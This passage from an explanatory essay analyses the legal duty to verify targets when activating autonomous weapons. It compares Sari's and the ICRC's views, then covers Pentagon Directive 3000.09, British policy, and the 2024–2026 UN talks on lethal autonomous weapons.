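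Limits also cannot satisfy people who believe that someone should decide on each death. Their objection applies to a Harpy attacking a warship's radar, even in an otherwise empty sea, because the ship has a crew, but not to Phalanx shooting down a missile with nobody on board. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that some limited forms of autonomous targeting are compatible with human dignity, provided people's intentions still determine who is attacked. Requiring a person to consider each life separately would also rule out many older weapons, since a gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it.

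## What must the person who activates the weapon decide, by law and by policy?

The laws of war impose duties on people who launch attacks, though no treaty yet requires meaningful human control over weapons. Someone who activates a weapon that finds its own target has to meet those duties without knowing exactly what it will hit.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol protects it. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary international law, so it also binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

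When states negotiated the article, Switzerland and Austria thought it could realistically apply only to senior commanders. A broader view has since prevailed. Under the British military manual, which Sari quotes, responsibility can extend from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. An officer who decides where and when to launch a Harpy therefore owes the duty, but a technician who launches it on orders, with nothing to decide, probably does not.

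"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. States rejected an absolute duty to ensure that every target was military, so an attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has not broken the rule. States disagree about how sure the attacker must be. Under Norway's manual, the target must be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks there should be no single fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would achieve and the harm an error would cause.

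A soldier can apply a standard like "reasonable certainty" without putting a number on it, but whoever sets up an autonomous weapon has to choose one, because the weapon attacks when a match scores above some threshold. Norway's wording, taken alone, seems to allow an attack on a match that is 51 per cent likely to be right, and nearly half of the attacks at that level would hit something other than a lawful target.

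The rule on proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Applying the rule depends on verification, because both the harm and the advantage depend on which object the attacker hits and what is around it.

Suppose a weapon searches an area with five enemy radars. Four stand on empty hilltops, and the fifth is next to a block of flats, where an attack would probably kill 20 civilians. If the weapon is equally likely to find each radar first, the expected harm is four deaths (20 ÷ 5), although none of the five possible attacks is likely to kill exactly four people. A commander might accept four deaths to destroy an important radar, yet refuse to attack the fifth one after seeing where it stood.

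### Four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty into four parts. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable the information is, and decides whether the target is a military objective in law. Finally, the attacker confirms that the object in front of the weapon is that same target, a step Sari calls individuation.

An attacker can fail at any of them. When Yugoslav forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991, their general, Pavle Strugar, could not defend the attack by suggesting that enemy troops might have been inside the walls, because the judges found no credible intelligence about the specific target. At Minab, if the leaks from the American inquiry are right, people had information about the school but failed to check whether it was still true. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter version of his argument,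 gives an example for the last part. An attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

Sari then considers who performs each part with two kinds of weapon, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael. The SPICE-250 learns what a type of target looks like and compares that with its camera image. In normal use, an operator assigns each munition a particular target. Rafael leaves users to set their own policy on whether it may attack something else if it cannot find that target. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

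| | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250, searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People assemble the library of radar signals; the weapon detects signals in its area | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon looks for objects with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon scores it | The same, but the weapon compares features it has learned |
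| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks the objects it finds and tracks the one it chooses |

In both cases, people complete only the legal characterisation before launch, but the second weapon's task is harder. People have defined the Harpy's target as an active hostile radar, and the Harpy detects the radar's signal directly. The second weapon has to rely on visual features that are usually associated with artillery but that some civilian vehicle might share. It also has to track the right object from detection until impact.

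Sari adds that if the weapon's software adjusted the target profile or the threshold by itself, it would be hard to tell whether the weapon was still applying people's legal characterisation or making a new one. The Red Cross holds that a state must repeat its legal review of a weapon whenever such learning affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

### Can anyone finish verifying at activation?

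The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people must make every legal judgment themselves and cannot delegate any to "machine processes". Because an autonomous weapon needs no further human intervention once activated, they must make these judgments before it starts searching. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. It points out that a treaty on landmines already applies some of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

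On this view, the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The person must also allow for foreseeable changes, such as civilians arriving.

That is possible only if the weapon can do only a few things. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military only while the enemy uses them for military purposes. A bus that carried soldiers to the front may be carrying commuters by the time the weapon finds it. The ICRC also wants to keep these weapons away from civilians and to prohibit their use against people. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one raising it to shoot.

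Sari concludes almost the opposite about activation. Nobody can complete the duty before the weapon has found an object, because the duty concerns that particular object. The duty continues after launch, and with a weapon like the Harpy, only the weapon can carry out the last part. The same applies to proportionality.

Sari has two further objections to the ICRC's position. First, the ICRC lets machines do technical tasks but not legal ones, yet matching a signal against a library to a set level of certainty is part of the legal duty to verify targets. Second, the ICRC insists that attackers keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If the attack begins at activation, something has to keep checking after that. Sari argues that if only people could make these judgments, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not go that far.

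The ICRC's position is more coherent than this suggests. Suppose a commander has good evidence that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are three enemy warships, and that nothing else could reach it before the weapon stops searching. The commander has verified all three ships without knowing which one the weapon will hit. Proportionality can work in the same way. If nobody lives near any of the five radars, no civilians would be harmed whichever one the weapon hits. The ICRC also accepts that a force attacking radars as part of a coordinated attack on an air-defence system can judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. So Sari's claim that nobody can assess proportionality without knowing the actual target holds only when the possible targets differ in ways that matter, or when the commander does not know whether they do.

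Sari is more persuasive about the text of Article 57. The article imposes the duty on people but does not forbid them to use machines to carry it out, just as a commander may rely on radar to identify an aircraft. On his reading, people must still take part if they can feasibly verify a target better than the machine. But if involving them would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, he thinks a sufficiently capable machine could do all four parts, provided the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

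That exception could become very wide, because a force can nearly always argue that it would lose an advantage by waiting for a person. The ICRC has a good answer, which is that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a crew could have used a munition with a video link and called off the attack when a family appeared, it cannot defend itself by saying that the Harpy it used had no such link.

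### What each view means for a weapon that searches

The two views agree about the Harpy more often than one might expect from the argument between them. Both would allow it to search an empty desert for air-defence radars. Over a city, the ICRC would reject it because some possible strikes would be unlawful. Sari would presumably reject it too, because the weapon cannot judge the harm to people beside a radar and no person could judge it on the weapon's behalf.

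They would disagree about a better weapon. Sari describes three ways to deal with the judgments that remain after activation. The weapon could return control to a person and send its sensor data, but this slows the attack. It could judge proportionality itself, which he agrees is beyond current technology. Or it could break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or civilian property, which would avoid the judgment but make the weapon much less useful.

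On Sari's view, a weapon of the last kind could be sent to search the area with five radars, because it would not attack the radar beside the flats. The ICRC would want to keep it out of any area where civilians are present. If the weapon failed to detect the flats one time in ten, one launch in 50 would still end in a strike beside them (1/5 × 1/10). A commander who accepted Sari's argument could weigh that risk against the value of the target. The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful seems to rule out such a calculation, even though people who choose targets themselves also make mistakes.

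Sari's approach therefore requires evidence of how often a weapon makes each kind of error in the intended place of use, which hardly anyone outside the armed forces has. The ICRC's limits are blunter but easier to apply, because an officer can find out whether civilians live in an area more easily than whether a weapon will recognise them.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not settle this legal dispute. According to Just Security, the American delegation to the UN said in 2016 that the Directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

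Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone who remains accountable for it. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive in 2023. In his account, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. Many people believe it requires a "human in the loop," but he says that phrase was left out intentionally.

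Some autonomous weapons need two additional reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before the military fields them. Horowitz describes these reviews as a simple checklist drawn from existing rules, including whether people can use the weapon lawfully. Defensive systems that protect bases and ships, non-lethal systems, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The Directive does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments.

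These reviews cover the weapon and its expected use, and they may take place years before anyone activates it. They can establish that a weapon works well against warships in open water, but not that a particular stretch of water is free of ferries on the day of an attack.

Horowitz gives examples of human judgment at activation. In one, a commander has authorised the use of force, and a pilot whose radio link is jammed launches a missile that looks for a target with image-recognition software and cannot be recalled. Horowitz sees little difference between this missile and today's radar-guided missiles except for its smarter seeker. In a harder case, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft into a war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft find and fire at them. The commander who approved the mission is responsible for what the aircraft do.

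Bombers are military by nature, so this mission would meet one of the ICRC's conditions. Meeting the others would depend on what else was flying there and what the commander knew about it. Horowitz says the decision must be informed but does not say how much information is enough. A commander who sends such aircraft into airspace that airliners also use has made a human decision and can be held accountable for it, but may have verified very little.

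Just Security reads the Directive to mean that the American military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapons for offensive use. If this means that the Directive prohibits them, it is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's account. The claim could still be true in the sense that no such weapon has passed the reviews. Just Security found no reports that the military had deployed one, and no official statement that it had not.

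Because the policy leaves so much open, a supplier's conditions can be stricter than the government's. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, partly over the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By Horowitz's account of the Directive, a fully autonomous weapon can be a lawful purpose, so Anthropic was asking for a limit that official policy did not contain.

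In June, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the Directive. That period ended in September, and the review may have changed the 2023 requirements described above.

Just Security argued during the review that the Directive needed clearer definitions more than an overhaul, and that the Pentagon should specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. It also pointed out that the Directive is written around the individual weapon, while in future the autonomy may lie in a network of AI agents that plan an attack and assign weapons to it. In such a network, it could be difficult to say which human act activated the weapon.

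### How British policy differs

For years Britain used a much narrower definition of autonomy than the United States. In doctrine published in 2017, the Ministry of Defence reserved the term for a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. A Harpy only compares signals with a library and does not understand intent, so it would apparently be automated under the British definition, though autonomous under the American one. Under its own definition, the British government could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up any existing weapon.

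The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI avoids much of this problem by focusing on what people must do. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this does not specify how much involvement is needed, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. But a British commander could no longer avoid that question by arguing that a Harpy is too simple to count as autonomous.

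### The UN talks

The UN negotiators have adopted similar language. A group of government experts works on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its chair said in a United Nations transcript that it had held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group drafted a common text without deciding whether it would become a treaty. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes its contents as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". (The initials stand for the group's official name.)

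The draft of 5 June 2026, as Sari reports it, calls for a level of human judgment and control appropriate to the context, but not constant direct control. It also says that a weapon's ability to identify, select and attack targets must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine.

The draft also requires a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must be responsible for the assessment, or that a person must make it. Sari accepts only the first meaning, while the second matches the ICRC's position. States could therefore agree on this wording and still disagree about whether a weapon may finish verifying its own target.

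Turkey's delegate said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment do not create legal standards beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding agreement. On that reading, the new text would give the person who activates a weapon no duties beyond those Article 57 already imposes.

In July the chair circulated a draft report with similar rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. The ICRC particularly wanted to keep the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions.

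But it found two serious omissions. The draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited them to targeting objects that are military by nature, as the drafts of May and December 2025 had. That limit would have barred an officer from sending a weapon to look for trucks that the enemy had borrowed from civilians. Under the new draft, the officer would have to judge before activating the weapon whether every truck it might find would still be in military use.

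The group completed a final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among its documents. The Convention's members then held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November they agreed that the experts should start developing international rules and gave them two years to draft a text. The members left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, dates the decision to 20 November and reports that the experts are to make a recommendation on whether the rules should be binding.

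Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the 128 member states did not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, and both governments have argued that existing law is enough. The United States also objects to the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz says implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

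Many more states want a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though some of them may not be among the Convention's 128 members. In September 2025, Brazil had told the experts on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The list in the states' working paper, CCW (2025), includes France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Israel, Turkey or Ukraine.

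The ICRC had hoped for more from the conference, and on 18 November, while it was under way, urged governments to protect meaningful human control without further delay. The experts now have until 2028 to write a text, but any government that opposed a treaty in Geneva can still block one when the experts finish.
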